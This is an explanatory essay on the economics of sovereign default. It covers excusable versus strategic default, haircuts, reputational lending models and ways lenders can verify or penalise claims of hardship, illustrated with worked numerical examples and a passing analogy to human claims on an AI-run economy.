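# Excusable and Strategic Default: State-Contingent Sovereign Repayment and Its Lessons for Human Claims on an AI Economy

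## What separates an excusable default from a strategic one?

Sovereign default is a government's failure to pay its debts on the agreed terms. Economists distinguish between excusable and strategic defaults. In an excusable default, a government pays less than it promised because of bad circumstances, such as a war or a deep recession, that its lenders knew might arise, and the lenders do not punish it. In a strategic default, the government could pay but chooses not to. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1988) makes roughly this distinction, but calls strategic default repudiation. The two can look identical when a payment is missed, and no court has the power to tell them apart and make the government pay.

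### Bonds, restructurings and haircuts

A government borrows money from investors by selling them sovereign bonds. Each bond is a promise to pay interest on fixed dates and to return the principal, the sum borrowed, when the bond matures.

Ethiopia is a current example. It has been in default since December 2023 on $1 billion of bonds that paid 6.625% a year and fell due in December 2024, according to Africa Confidential's *Abiy nears deal on Africa's longest Eurobond default* (2026). On November 25, 2026, the finance ministry offered holders $880 million of new bonds in exchange, with the principal to be repaid in installments by July 2029. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026) reports that this is a 12% cut in principal. Holders have until December 11 to respond.

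An exchange of old debt for new debt on easier terms is a restructuring, and the share of value that creditors lose in it is the haircut. The haircut usually differs from the cut in principal, because money that comes later is worth less than money that comes now. Hatchondo and Martinez, in *Sovereign debt and default risk*, give the usual formula:

haircut = 1 − (present value of new payments ÷ present value of old payments)

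Present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today, discounted at the yield on the country's bonds just after the exchange. Suppose a government owes $100 today and persuades its creditors to wait five years for the same $100, without interest. At a yield of 10%, the new promise is worth about $62, so the haircut is 38% even though the principal has not changed. Deals of this general type are common. In 52% of the restructurings studied in *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), the government gained time but no reduction in face value.

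### Why creditors can rarely collect

When a company stops paying its debts, its creditors can sue, and a court can make it hand over assets, restructure or close. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) gives two reasons why this threat is much weaker against a government. Most of what a government owns, including its future revenue, lies inside its own borders, and it cannot credibly promise to give those assets up. The law also shields much of what it keeps abroad.

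Sovereign immunity was nearly complete in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, when creditors could not sue a government in a foreign court without its consent. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 allowed private suits over a foreign government's commercial activity, and Britain passed a similar law in 1978. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held, in a case against Argentina, that suspending payments due in the United States fell within the American act. Creditors can now win a judgment fairly easily, but collecting on it is harder. Central bank reserves generally remain immune, and some governments have placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has special legal protection.

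Persistent creditors sometimes gain. The Dart family had bought $1.4 billion of defaulted Brazilian debt at large discounts. It refused a 1993 exchange that every other creditor accepted, sued in New York, and came out much better than the others did.

Creditors can no longer use force either. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 over unpaid debts, and Venezuela soon came to terms. *Why do governments default, and why don't they default more often?* (Buiter and Rahbari, 2013) notes that gunboat collection fell out of use at about that time, and argues that governments today pay almost entirely out of self-interest. A government may want to borrow again, and default hurts the domestic banks that hold its bonds and weakens general respect for contracts at home.

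The difference between excusable and strategic default matters to anyone with a claim on a party too strong to be forced to pay, such as bondholders with a claim on a government or a population with a claim on an economy run by AI systems. The stronger party has no reason to pay what it can in a bad year if claimants punish every shortfall, and no reason to pay in full in a good year if they accept every excuse.

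### What counts as a default

There is no single agreed definition. Ams, Baqir and colleagues, in *Sovereign Default*, propose three categories:

- A technical default is a breach of contract that rating agencies and other outsiders regard as minor. In July 1998 Venezuela paid the interest on a local-currency bond a week late and explained that the person who signed the checks had been unavailable. Moody's, a rating agency, treated the episode as technical, though it still downgraded the country because of a pattern of similar lapses.
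- A contractual default is a breach that outsiders do count. This is the ordinary legal sense, and the typical case is a payment still missing after a grace period of about 30 days.
- A substantive default breaks no term of the contract but leaves creditors worse off. In its debt exchange of March 2012, Greece missed no payment and modified its contracts without breaching them, yet its creditors took deep losses.

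The substantive category is large. Hatchondo and Martinez cite a count in which 38% of restructurings between 1978 and 2010 came before any missed payment.

None of these categories settles whether a default was excusable. They are based on events that an outsider can date and check, such as a missed payment or an exchange on worse terms, while an excuse depends on why the government defaulted. Ethiopia's default is contractual and Greece's was substantive, but a lender can't infer from either label whether the government had the money. Economists also call a default "hard" when a government stops paying and refuses to negotiate in good faith, and "soft" when it works out terms with its creditors. This distinction doesn't settle the question either, because a government with ample means can still negotiate politely.

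"Repudiation" has two meanings. Grossman and Van Huyck use it for nonpayment beyond what lenders had understood they would excuse. Lawyers use it when a government rejects the obligation itself, as Russia did after the 1917 revolution and Ecuador did in 2008 with two bonds it called illegitimate. Ecuador ended up with debt relief of nearly two-thirds. A government can default strategically without denying that it owes the money.

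### Cannot pay or will not pay

The obvious test of an excuse is whether the government was able to pay, but this is hard to judge because a government can nearly always raise taxes or cut spending a little further. Buiter and Rahbari argue that outside the poorest countries, default is a matter of "won't pay" rather than "can't pay".

Their arithmetic shows where politics comes in. To stop its debt from growing faster than the economy, a government needs a primary surplus (revenue minus all spending other than interest) of

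s = d × (r − g) ÷ (1 + g)

where s is the surplus and d the debt, both as shares of GDP, r is the real interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of real GDP. A country with debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 3% and growth of 2% needs a surplus of about 1% of GDP, on average, for as long as those conditions last. Rearranged, the same formula gives the largest debt that a government can carry:

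maximum debt = maximum surplus × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g)

The largest sustainable debt then depends on the maximum surplus the government can run. Economic and technical limits help to set that maximum, but Buiter and Rahbari expect political limits to bind first, and they point to the anti-austerity protests in the euro area. Suppose voters once tolerated a surplus of 2% of GDP but now accept only 1%. With the same interest and growth rates, the largest sustainable debt drops from about 204% of GDP to 102%, even though the country's farms, factories and exports are unchanged. Its government may well announce that it cannot pay, when it could pay if it were willing to lose office.

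Buiter and Rahbari allow exceptions, such as Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and the countries that qualify for the international debt relief program for heavily indebted poor countries. Some people call even these defaults voluntary, arguing that a nation's land, capital and future labor are worth more than its government's debt. Buiter and Rahbari reply that this distorts the normal meaning of "voluntary", and they seem right.

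Knowing what caused a default is not much help in telling whether it was excusable or strategic. Ams and colleagues contrast misfortune, such as a natural disaster or a spike in world interest rates, with mismanagement at home, but concede that the two are hard to separate cleanly. Careful governments build buffers against shocks, so the harm from bad luck depends partly on earlier choices.

Excusability is distinct from ability to pay, and writers define the terms differently. *Public Debt under Excusable Default* uses a narrow definition, in which a government defaults only when all the money it can raise falls short of what it owes. For Grossman and Van Huyck, a default is excusable if lenders understood beforehand that they would receive less in such circumstances. By that test, lenders may excuse a government that could, with enough hardship, have paid in full. West Germany's 1953 settlement,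 which wrote down its external debt by about half, is an example. Buiter and Rahbari list it as a voluntary default, but they think it probably did little to make investors expect another because the events behind it were so extraordinary.

### An excuse that outsiders can check

Suppose a farmer rents a field for 100 sacks of grain a year, with the understanding that the rent falls to 40 sacks after a drought. The landlord holds a state-contingent claim, which means the payment depends on the state of the world, or the circumstances when the rent falls due. The arrangement works because drought is a verifiable state, which both the landlord and the neighbors can check by looking at the field. If the rent fell whenever the farmer's back hurt, the landlord would have no way to check, and the farmer would probably report back pain every year.

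Government bonds rarely adjust payments for events such as droughts. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, explain that the standard contract fixes payments in a set currency on set dates, and that flexibility comes afterward through renegotiation, rescheduling and haircuts. They suggest that the parties leave out contingencies because a government may be able to manipulate the economy or the statistics on which payment would depend, and even where it cannot, creditors may be unable to verify the true state of the economy. GDP-linked bonds, which pay more when national output rises and less when it falls, are one exception. For most debt, any excuse for default has to rest on an unwritten understanding.

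### Three regularities in the record

Grossman and Van Huyck inferred such an understanding from three patterns in the history of sovereign debt. Defaults happen in identifiably bad times, they are usually partial, and governments can usually borrow again soon afterward. Later data broadly support all three.

Aguiar and Amador report a study by Tomz and Wright of when countries default, covering 169 episodes in a sample of 175 countries. Output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began. But more than a third of the episodes began with output at or above trend, and countries often went through slumps without defaulting. Bad times can also take forms other than low output. Ams and colleagues cite research finding that five of the six main waves of external default since 1815 followed a sudden stop in international capital flows together with a collapse in commodity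 prices, both of which lenders anywhere in the world can observe.

The evidence on partial payment is stronger. Graf von Luckner and colleagues compiled data on 327 restructurings with foreign private creditors since 1815 and found an average haircut of around 45%. Creditors lost everything in only about 3% of defaults, and those coincided with wars, revolutions or the break-up of states.

Ams and colleagues cite a finding that most defaulters regained access to international markets within one or two years of a crisis. Newer studies that account for the size of the haircut find longer exclusion. Settlement itself takes 3.2 years on average in the data that Hatchondo and Martinez use. Ethiopia's bondholders bargained for the chance to lend it more. The preliminary deal of June 2026 included a warrant to buy up to $1 billion of a future Ethiopian bond at a market-linked interest rate, according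 to CNBC Africa's *Creditors Back Ethiopia’s Plan to Restructure Eurobond Debt* (2026). Ethiopia can settle the warrant in cash, up to a cap of $90 million, so it is partly extra compensation, but the bondholders' interest in lending again still suggests that they don't consider Ethiopia a cheat.

These facts make more sense if lenders knew when they bought the bonds that they would receive less in bad times, and charged for it, than if default was a plain breach of trust. A government bent on cheating would not need to wait for a slump or stop at 45%, and lenders who felt cheated would presumably stay away. Suppose a safe loan pays 3%, and a lender sees a one-in-ten chance of a bad year in which the government will pay only 55% of what it owes. The lender breaks even at an interest rate of about 7.9%. For each $100 lent, it collects $107.85 nine times out of ten and about $59.30 the other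 time, for an average of $103. The extra 4.9 percentage points work like an insurance premium, which the government pays in good years so that it can pay less in bad ones.

Other explanations remain possible. Aguiar and Amador point out that creditors who negotiate under threat of default may accept less because the alternative is nothing, in which case the size of the payment reflects bargaining power more than any prior understanding. Investors may return because they have short memories. The defaults that began in ordinary or good times also fit the insurance account poorly, unless those countries were in trouble that output figures do not capture. And the higher interest rate compensates lenders for the bad years only if the government pays it, but the rate by itself gives the government no reason to pay in the good years, when it owes the most.

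## How can lenders forgive some defaults and still be repaid?

A government has a reason to pay in good years if paying keeps lenders willing to lend again on the same terms. Grossman and Van Huyck modeled this in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (working paper 1985, article 1988). In the model, lenders stop lending for good after any default that isn't excusable. The debtor pays because losing the lenders' trust would leave it worse off than paying. Economists call this a reputational equilibrium.

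### A loan that doubles as insurance

Every debt in the model lasts one period, such as a year. In each period the government decides how much of last period's debt to pay, how much new debt to issue, and how much it plans to pay on the new debt in each state of the world that could follow. It invests the money it borrows. What it can spend is

spending = return on investment + other income − debt payment

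Other income depends on luck. It can stand for the rest of national income, and spending is then the consumption of the whole population. Or the government can be a ruler who runs the country like a private business and lives on the taxes left over after the expenses of survival. A bad state of the world might then be a foreign threat or unrest at home. Grossman and Van Huyck suggest that this second reading may be more realistic.

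Lenders are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average return. They also compete with one another, and competition pushes the interest rate down until they just break even:

average payment across all states = amount lent × (1 + safe interest rate)

Suppose that a government borrows 20 every period and that the safe interest rate is 5%, so lenders need 21 on average. The government earns 26 by investing the 20. Its other income is 40 in good states, which have a probability of 0.8, and 20 in bad states, which have a probability of 0.2. The average is 36. If the government could bind itself in advance, its best plan in the model would be

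payment = other income − average other income + amount lent × (1 + safe interest rate)

The repayment is 25 in a good state (40 − 36 + 21) and 5 in a bad one (20 − 36 + 21). Lenders break even because the expected repayment is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21. The government has 41 to spend in either state, so the lenders bear all of its risk. The bond would formally promise 25, an interest rate of 25%. In a bad state the government would default on 20 of the 25, and its lenders would excuse the default.

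Ordinary insurance could serve the same purpose, but the government would have to collect from its insurers after a disaster, and there might be many of them. With a loan, the lenders hand over the money first, and in bad times the government keeps part of it by repaying less, without waiting for anyone to confirm the loss.

### Why pay 25 in a good year?

No real government can bind itself like this. For comparison, Grossman and Van Huyck consider a government that ignores how its conduct today affects lending tomorrow. It pays nothing in any state, because it can spend whatever it withholds. Lenders expect this and lend nothing, which leaves the government worse off than if it could have convinced them that it would pay.

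Now suppose that lenders remember past payments. As long as every payment has matched the plan, they expect the next one to match it too. After a single repudiation they expect never to be paid again, so it is in each lender's own interest to refuse new loans, and no organized boycott is needed. The government can pay 5 in a bad state and keep lenders' trust, because that payment matches the plan, but paying 5 in a good state ends its borrowing. This assumes that lenders can see which state has occurred, and the argument would be more complicated if they couldn't.

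The plan holds only if, in every state,

gain from withholding payment now ≤ discounted value of staying trusted

For the arithmetic, treat the government as risk-neutral too. Borrowing earns it 26 and costs it 21 on average, so trust is worth 5 a period, starting next period. How much that is worth today depends on the government's patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received a period from now. A stream of 5 a period that starts next period is worth 5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ). In a good state the government can gain 25 by withholding payment, so it pays only if

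25 ≤ 5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

In the good state, this requires a discount factor of at least 5/6. In a bad state, the government can gain only 5 by repudiating, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough. The government is most tempted to repudiate in the good state, when it owes the most, so a plan it would honor then is one it would honor in every state.

### What the excuse costs and what it buys

If lenders accepted no excuses and demanded a flat 21 in every state, the government would need a discount factor of only 21/26, or about 0.808, to keep repaying. Lenders who accept 5 in a bad state give up 16 compared with the flat loan. Good states are four times as common, so lenders must charge 4 more in each one to recover the loss. This larger payment makes the government more tempted to repudiate in good states. A risk-neutral government with a discount factor of 0.82 would honor the flat loan but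 repudiate the forgiving one.

A risk-neutral government gets nothing in return for this, because it doesn't mind swings in income. A risk-averse government minds them because an extra unit of money matters more to it when it is poor. If it loses the lenders' trust, it loses a steady income as well as the profit on its investments, and its spending swings between 40 and 20. It also gains less from repudiating in a good state, when it is already comfortable.

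These effects can reverse the comparison. Suppose the government's satisfaction equals the logarithm of its spending, a standard way to represent moderate risk aversion. Keeping to the plan gives it ln 41, or 3.714, every period. Without loans it would average 0.8 × ln 40 + 0.2 × ln 20, or 3.550, so keeping lenders' trust is worth about 0.163 a period. Repudiating in a good state would raise its spending from 41 to 66 for one period, a gain of 0.476. The government pays if its discount factor is at least 0.745.

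Under the flat loan, the same government is most tempted to withhold payment in the bad state, when paying 21 leaves it 25 to spend and withholding leaves it 46. It needs a discount factor of at least about 0.815 to keep paying. In this case, lenders who forgive bad years can collect from a less patient government than lenders who forgive nothing can.

### The lending ceiling

If the government would fail the test in good states, lenders won't offer the full loan. Grossman and Van Huyck call this limit a binding lending ceiling. If the risk-neutral government in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.8, trust is worth 20 to it, less than the 25 it owes in a good state. Lenders can't solve this by charging a higher interest rate, because that would increase the payment and reduce the profit that makes trust valuable.

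Lenders can forgive some defaults and still be repaid if they lend less, provided the government funds its best investments first. For example, if the first 10 it borrows returns 15 and each further unit returns 1.1, then 20 still returns 26. Lenders who grant the same proportion of relief in bad states can then lend about 15.2, at which the good-state payment and the value of trust are both about 19. If they lent any more, the government would repudiate in the first good year.

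Lenders could instead offer less forgiveness. With a discount factor of 0.81, trust is worth about 21.3, so lenders can expect at most that much in a good state. To break even on a loan of 20, they would need about 19.7 in a bad state, so the relief would shrink from 20 to less than 2. In the original model, a ceiling on repayment can leave the government with too little insurance, too little money for investment, or both.

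Several conditions tighten the ceiling:

- An impatient government puts less value on future loans, as the examples show.
- A government with low risk aversion has less use for insurance. In the loan example, the required discount factor is 0.745 with logarithmic preferences and 0.833 with none.
- Low returns on investment make borrowing less valuable. If the loan of 20 earned 24 instead of 26, trust would be worth only 3 a period and the required discount factor would rise to 25/28, or about 0.893.
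- Risk-averse lenders charge for carrying the government's risk, which also leaves it less to lose.

Grossman and Van Huyck (1987), in *Nominally Denominated Sovereign Debt, Risk Shifting, and Reputation*, also account for the government's chance of staying in power. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% chance of losing power each period acts as if the factor were 0.855, and would still pay the 25. If the chance of losing power is 20%, the effective factor falls to 0.76 and the ruler would not pay.

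Trust is also worth less to a government if lenders may forget a repudiation. With a discount factor of 0.9, trust is worth 45 if lenders never forget, but only about 23.7 if there is a 10% chance each period that they do, which is too little to secure a payment of 25. The permanent punishment in the 1985 model is therefore a convenient assumption, and allowing trust to recover has the same effect as making the government less patient. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), trust does recover, and a country's interest rate falls and its debt rises as its last default recedes. A quick return to borrowing after a repudiation removes much of the reason to pay, but after an excusable default it does no harm to the arrangement, because the government broke no understanding.

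### What if the defaulter takes its money elsewhere?

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, argue that reputation can't support any sovereign debt. Lenders may refuse to lend to a defaulter, but foreign banks and insurers will still accept its cash. A defaulter can therefore buy what they call a cash-in-advance contract, in which the government pays up front and a foreign investor later pays it an amount that depends on the state of the world. The investor doesn't need to trust the government, because the government owes nothing more after paying up front.

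In the loan example, the government has 66 in hand in a good state, 40 from other income and 26 from its investment, and it owes 25. If it repudiates, it can put 20 of its own money into next period's investment and spend 3.81 on a policy that pays 20 if the next state is bad, a fair price because 0.2 × 20 ÷ 1.05 = 3.81. That leaves about 42.2 to spend, more than the 41 it would have after paying its lenders. Next period it has 66 in hand again, whether the state is good (40 + 26) or bad (20 + 26 + 20), so it can do the same thing forever.

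How the government fares after repudiating thus depends on what it can still do with its money:

| The government's course | Spending now, in a good state | Later good states | Later bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying its lenders | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Repudiates, and can neither save nor insure | 66 | 40 | 20 |
| Repudiates, and can save but not insure | 46 | 46 | 26 |
| Repudiates, and can both save and insure | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

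The original model allows only the outcome in the second row. In the last row, defaulting makes the government better off immediately and in every later period, so it would not pay however patient it was.

The general proof follows the same lines. When the country's debt is as high as it will ever be relative to the market value of its future income, the country can stop paying and use the money it withholds as collateral for a series of cash-in-advance contracts. These contracts give it everything the loan would have given it in later periods, and cost less than the debt payments would have. Lenders can work this out for any positive amount of debt, so they lend nothing. The proof's only assumption about the country's preferences is that it prefers more to less, so greater risk aversion doesn't make lending possible. The proof also assumes that the country's future income has a finite market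 value, which roughly requires interest rates to stay above the growth rate.

Governments do borrow, and Bulow and Rogoff attribute this to direct sanctions, such as seizing a defaulter's assets abroad or obstructing its trade. They prove that a country's debt can't exceed the present value of the penalties its creditors can impose. A good repayment record wouldn't raise that limit. If creditors could inflict damage worth 1 a year, for example, the country could borrow about 20 at an interest rate of 5%.

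*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, also by Bulow and Rogoff, treats forgiveness as the outcome of a bargain. The parties can renegotiate at any time, and the country can borrow only as much as creditors expect to extract from it in those talks. Creditors accept less in a bad year because their threats will bring in no more, and the country has no reputation for repayment to protect. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten." If they are right, the distinction between excusable and strategic default has little to do with why governments pay.

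### Can savings and insurance replace trust?

Grossman and Han (1999), in *Sovereign debt and consumption smoothing*, point out that the answer depends on what a government can still do after it defaults. They find it unrealistic to assume that a defaulter can insure itself against low national income, because ordinary insurance of that kind doesn't seem to exist. They also find it unrealistic to assume that a defaulter can't save, because nothing stops a government from saving after it loses access to loans. They therefore study the case in which a defaulter can save but can't borrow or insure.

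A government that can save has one less reason to repay, because it can finance its own investment. In the third row of the table, it does so and averages 42 a period, more than the 41 it gets by paying, so a risk-neutral government would repudiate. Any remaining reason to pay must come from the insurance in the loan, and Grossman and Han show that whether insurance gives the government a reason to pay depends on how the loan provides it.

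Suppose first that the government borrows more in bad years and must always repay in full. Once it reaches its debt limit, it can't spend more than its income until it has repaid some of the debt. If it repudiated, it would have to save before it could do so, which leaves it just as free to smooth its spending but without the debt to carry. It would repudiate at any positive limit, so lenders must set the limit at zero.

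The result changes if the government varies its payments instead. Suppose it has no investment project and borrows about 15.2 each period purely for insurance, keeping the money in safe assets that grow to 16. It pays lenders 20 in a good state and nothing in a bad one. Its spending is then 36 either way (40 + 16 − 20, or 20 + 16), and lenders still break even. Savings could cover one or two bad years, but a long enough run would exhaust any reserve. The loan brings relief in every bad year, however many come in a row. A government that repudiated its debt would lose this insurance and couldn't replace it with savings, so it will honor the debt as long as the amount isn't too large.

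In this setting, lenders can be repaid because they forgive some defaults. This is the best reply to Bulow and Rogoff that accepts their assumptions, but forgiveness may not support much debt. With the logarithmic preferences used earlier, the government in the table would slightly prefer the third row to paying its lenders, so the loan of 20 would fail. The loan might work if the government were more risk-averse.

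The argument also depends on the absence of insurance. Bulow and Rogoff concede that a country may be unable to insure its own national income, but note that much of its risk depends on events elsewhere. An oil exporter, for instance, can insure against a fall in oil prices. Only the risks that no foreign asset can cover would support debt backed by reputation, and they expect those risks to be small. They also find it hard to imagine a misfortune that thousands of competing lenders can observe but no one can write into a contract.

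Lenders will accept an excuse only if they can check it, but the easier it is to check, the easier it should be for an outside insurer to sell cover against it. The 1987 paper on nominal debt offers one way around this problem. It assumes that contracts tied to a government's tax revenue cost too much to write, verify and enforce, but a government can borrow in its own currency instead. When output falls, prices rise, and the real value of the debt falls just when tax revenue is low. Lenders don't have to measure the revenue, but they watch the exchange rate, or the currency's value in gold, to check that the government isn't causing the inflation on purpose.

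A lack of insurance may not be enough by itself to sustain debt, however. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017), in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks*, extend the objection to economies with uninsurable risks and changing interest rates. Debt is still unsustainable if a defaulter loses only the right to borrow and the present value of the country's income is finite even under the most optimistic valuation. They also give examples in which the present value isn't finite and debt survives. Grossman and Han's reply therefore works only if lenders' forgiveness provides insurance that the government can't reproduce by saving.

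Debt can also be sustained if interest rates are low enough. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) show that the loss of future borrowing is then a sufficient penalty to support debt, and that borrowers can roll over what they owe from period to period. An earlier draft of their paper relates this result to how the interest rate compares with the economy's growth rate. In the loan example, a defaulter that can save and insure gains about 1.2 a period, which is the income from the 25 it refused to pay. That gain would disappear at an interest rate of zero, which helps explain why low rates support debt.

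### Would anyone honor a defaulter's deposit?

A government that repudiates its debt and puts its money abroad has to trust the bank or insurer that holds it. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, drop the assumption that such firms always keep their word. In their model no court can enforce anything against anyone, and lending survives through what they call cheating the cheater. If a borrower misses a payment, lenders suspend dealings until it pays them enough that they get the benefit of resuming. If a new lender deals with the borrower in the meantime, the old lender offers to take the borrower back if it cheats the new one. Potential new lenders foresee this and stay away. Kletzer and Wright note that the Maghribi traders of the late Middle Ages punished cheats in a similar way.

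A short suspension that ends with a payment to the lenders repairs another weakness in the 1985 model. Permanent exclusion hurts lenders as well as the borrower, so after a repudiation both sides would be tempted to abandon the exclusion and make a new deal. A government that expected this would have less to fear from repudiating. When lenders will be paid at the end of a short suspension, they have no reason to let the borrower off early.

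But governments don't live under complete anarchy. Courts protect many of the deposits and reserves they hold abroad, so a defaulter can probably save safely. It is less clear that it could buy a large insurance policy tailored to its own bad luck. The most realistic of the three cases is therefore the one in which a defaulter can save but not insure, although finding out how much defaulters actually lose requires evidence on how they fare in credit markets.

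Other replies give governments reasons to pay that don't depend on forgiveness. Panizza and colleagues describe several:

- In a model by Amador, political parties take turns in power and save too little, since a rival may spend whatever they leave behind. A government with no cash can't buy insurance in advance, so it still needs lenders.
- In a model by Wright, banks earn a profit by lending together. A bank that deals with a defaulter loses its place in later syndicates, which gives it a reason to join in the punishment.
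- Cole and Kehoe suppose that a default also changes how other groups, such as workers, judge the government. It can replace its lenders with savings, but it has no such substitute for the trust of its workers.

Bulow and Rogoff accept that default may damage relationships outside the credit market, but say that a country could then borrow only as much as it would lose from that damage. Broner, Martin and Ventura, in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, show that foreigners can invest safely even without penalties for default if they can resell their claims. If default looks likely, foreign holders can sell to the country's own residents, whom its government does not want to hurt. This works only if markets function well and the government can't treat foreign and domestic holders differently. The argument also explains repayment better than it explains partial default in bad times.

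### When should a trustworthy government default?

Even a government that always kept its word might plan to default sometimes. Adam and Grill study such a government in *Optimal Sovereign Default*. Before it borrows, it decides in which states of the world it will pay less than the full amount due, and lenders set the interest rate to account for those shortfalls. It can also save abroad or adjust investment at home. The bonds specify fixed payments, and each default wastes resources in proportion to the amount withheld.

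If default wastes nothing, the result is similar to Grossman and Van Huyck's. The government defaults to some extent in every state except the best, and its spending stays constant. If default wastes as much as it saves, the government never defaults. Between these extremes, its decision depends on its wealth and on the size and persistence of the shock. A rich country can draw on its savings and pay in full, but a country that is close to its borrowing limit or facing a large and lasting loss of output does better to default on part of its debt.

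Commitment also changes the effect of default costs. An uncommitted government repays only to avoid those costs, so higher costs allow it to borrow more. When it defaults, it defaults on everything, because in the version of the model used for this comparison, lenders don't later punish a total default more severely than a partial one. For a committed government, higher costs make relief in bad times more expensive and reduce the amount it can borrow. Adam and Grill suggest that their model with commitment may fit the record of partial defaults in bad times, though bargaining could also explain the partial payments.

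To work out how severe a downturn must be to justify default, they estimate that lenders lose about 6% of the defaulted amount on top of the missing payments. Their main calculations set the total cost of default, including the borrower's share, at 10%. At that level, an ordinary recession justifies default only when a country's foreign debt is close to the most it could ever sustain. At the levels of foreign debt countries actually have, even a temporary disaster that cuts output by about a fifth doesn't justify default. Because default costs this much, a country does better to get through a temporary slump by using its savings and borrowing more.

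Greece is the exception. By 2014 its output was almost 40% below its pre-crisis trend, and much of the fall was unexpected. Adam and Grill calculate that Greece should have defaulted in both 2010 and 2011, withholding more each time than the roughly €68.5 billion it withheld from foreign lenders in 2012. This holds as long as default cost no more than 22% of the amount withheld. The best policy could have permanently raised Greek consumption by up to half a percentage point, but the actual default achieved little of this. For Italy, Portugal and Spain, default would have made sense only if it cost less than 10% of the amount withheld, and for Ireland less than 12.5%.

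The Greek figures need some care because the ideal defaults in 2010 and 2011 often exceed all the Greek debt that foreigners held. This is possible because, in the model, Greece borrows more in advance and keeps the proceeds in safe foreign bonds. The calculation also assumes that lenders had charged for the risk of default from the start, but Adam and Grill note that in 2007 investors demanded almost no extra interest on Greek bonds, so they received little compensation for insuring Greece. Those investors may have thought a collapse very unlikely, or expected a rescue.

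## What if lenders cannot tell whether the hardship is real?

In the loan example, lenders could see which state had occurred. Suppose instead that only the government knows whether its other income is 40 or 20. It owes 25 in a good state and 5 in a bad one, so in a good state it can plead hardship and pay 5 instead of 25. If the plea carries no penalty, the government will make it every time. Lenders then collect 5 a period but need an average of 21, so they withdraw the offer.

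Dovis (2013), in *Efficient Sovereign Default*, concludes that lenders can insure a borrower against hardship only if claiming hardship carries some penalty. Theorists have found several ways to impose that penalty, which differ mainly in how much of it falls on governments that told the truth.

### Paying to check

Lenders may be able to find out by paying for an audit. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a borrower whose income is random and visible only to the borrower. An audit reveals the income without error but uses up resources. The parties agree in advance on the conditions for an audit and what the borrower will pay in each case.

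The payment must be the same in every unaudited state, because a borrower who could choose among several unaudited payments would always choose the smallest. In the audited states, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than that fixed sum, or the borrower wouldn't ask for an audit. Townsend shows that the best such contract calls for audits only when income falls below a threshold. Such a contract closely resembles an ordinary company bond, which pays a fixed amount unless the company does badly and goes through a costly bankruptcy. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where small losses lead to no claim.

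But auditing every plea is wasteful. If a borrower caught lying loses everything, the parties can audit less often without encouraging lies. Townsend notes that tax authorities and bank examiners already audit partly at random.

Suppose the government in the loan example is risk-neutral and has a discount factor of 0.97, an audit costs 2, and lenders never again lend to a government caught lying. Future loans are then worth about 160 to the government, so a one-in-eight chance of an audit is enough to deter a lie that gains it 20. An honest government never loses its lenders, and auditing one plea in eight costs an average of 0.05 a period, compared with 0.4 for auditing every plea.

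Two things can go wrong with this arrangement. Once the threat has stopped governments from lying, every audit confirms a true plea, so lenders could save money by skipping it. Townsend assumes that a device both sides trust, such as an urn, picks which cases to audit. A government can also refuse to open its books, since no court can compel it. Lenders would then have to treat the refusal as an admission that the plea is false.

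Governments accept a version of this bargain from one another. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models World Trade Organization rules that let a government set any tariff below a negotiated cap but require it to verify its circumstances before going above the cap.

### Punishing every plea

If lenders cannot verify hardship, they can still deter false claims by attaching a penalty to every claim. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes this approach in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price may mean weak demand or secret overproduction. Whenever the price falls low enough, the firms compete fully for a time. The threat of these price wars deters every firm from overproducing, so the wars that do occur follow weak demand and punish firms that did nothing wrong.

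Lenders can treat pleas of hardship in the same way. Let V be the value of trust at the start of a period, before the state is known, including the 5 that the government expects to gain from borrowing in that period. If states are visible, the government keeps its lenders forever, and

V = 5 + 0.97 × V, so V = 5 ÷ 0.03, or about 167

Now suppose that states are hidden and that any plea, true or false, ends trust with probability p. A false plea saves the government 20 today and puts next period's V at risk. The government tells the truth if

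p × 0.97 × V ≥ 20

Lenders do best to set p just high enough to make the two sides equal. True pleas come in 20% of periods, and each one costs the government an expected 20 in lost trust, exactly the amount that deters a lie. The value of trust is therefore

V = 5 + 0.97 × V − 0.2 × 20, so V = 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33

and the probability is p = 20 ÷ (0.97 × 33.3), or about 0.62. Four-fifths of the value of trust has disappeared, although the government never lies. It loses its lenders after about eight periods on average, always following a bad year that really happened.

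Lenders could suspend lending instead of ending it for good, but at these numbers the suspension would have to last about 32 periods after every plea. The government must also be more patient to honor the loan at all. Its discount factor must be at least 25/26, or about 0.962, when states are hidden, compared with 5/6 when they are visible, because the lending relationship is worth less and the government therefore has less reason to pay the 25.

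Dooley and Verma (2003), in *Rescue Packages and Output Losses Following Crises*, find the same loss in a model where the punishment is a recession. Suppose the interest rate is zero and a government borrows 13 for a project. The project earns enough to repay with probability 0.8 and otherwise earns nothing. It will yield another 20 in the next period unless the government defaults and negotiations fail, in which case the 20 is lost. If negotiations succeed after a default, creditors take half of the 20.

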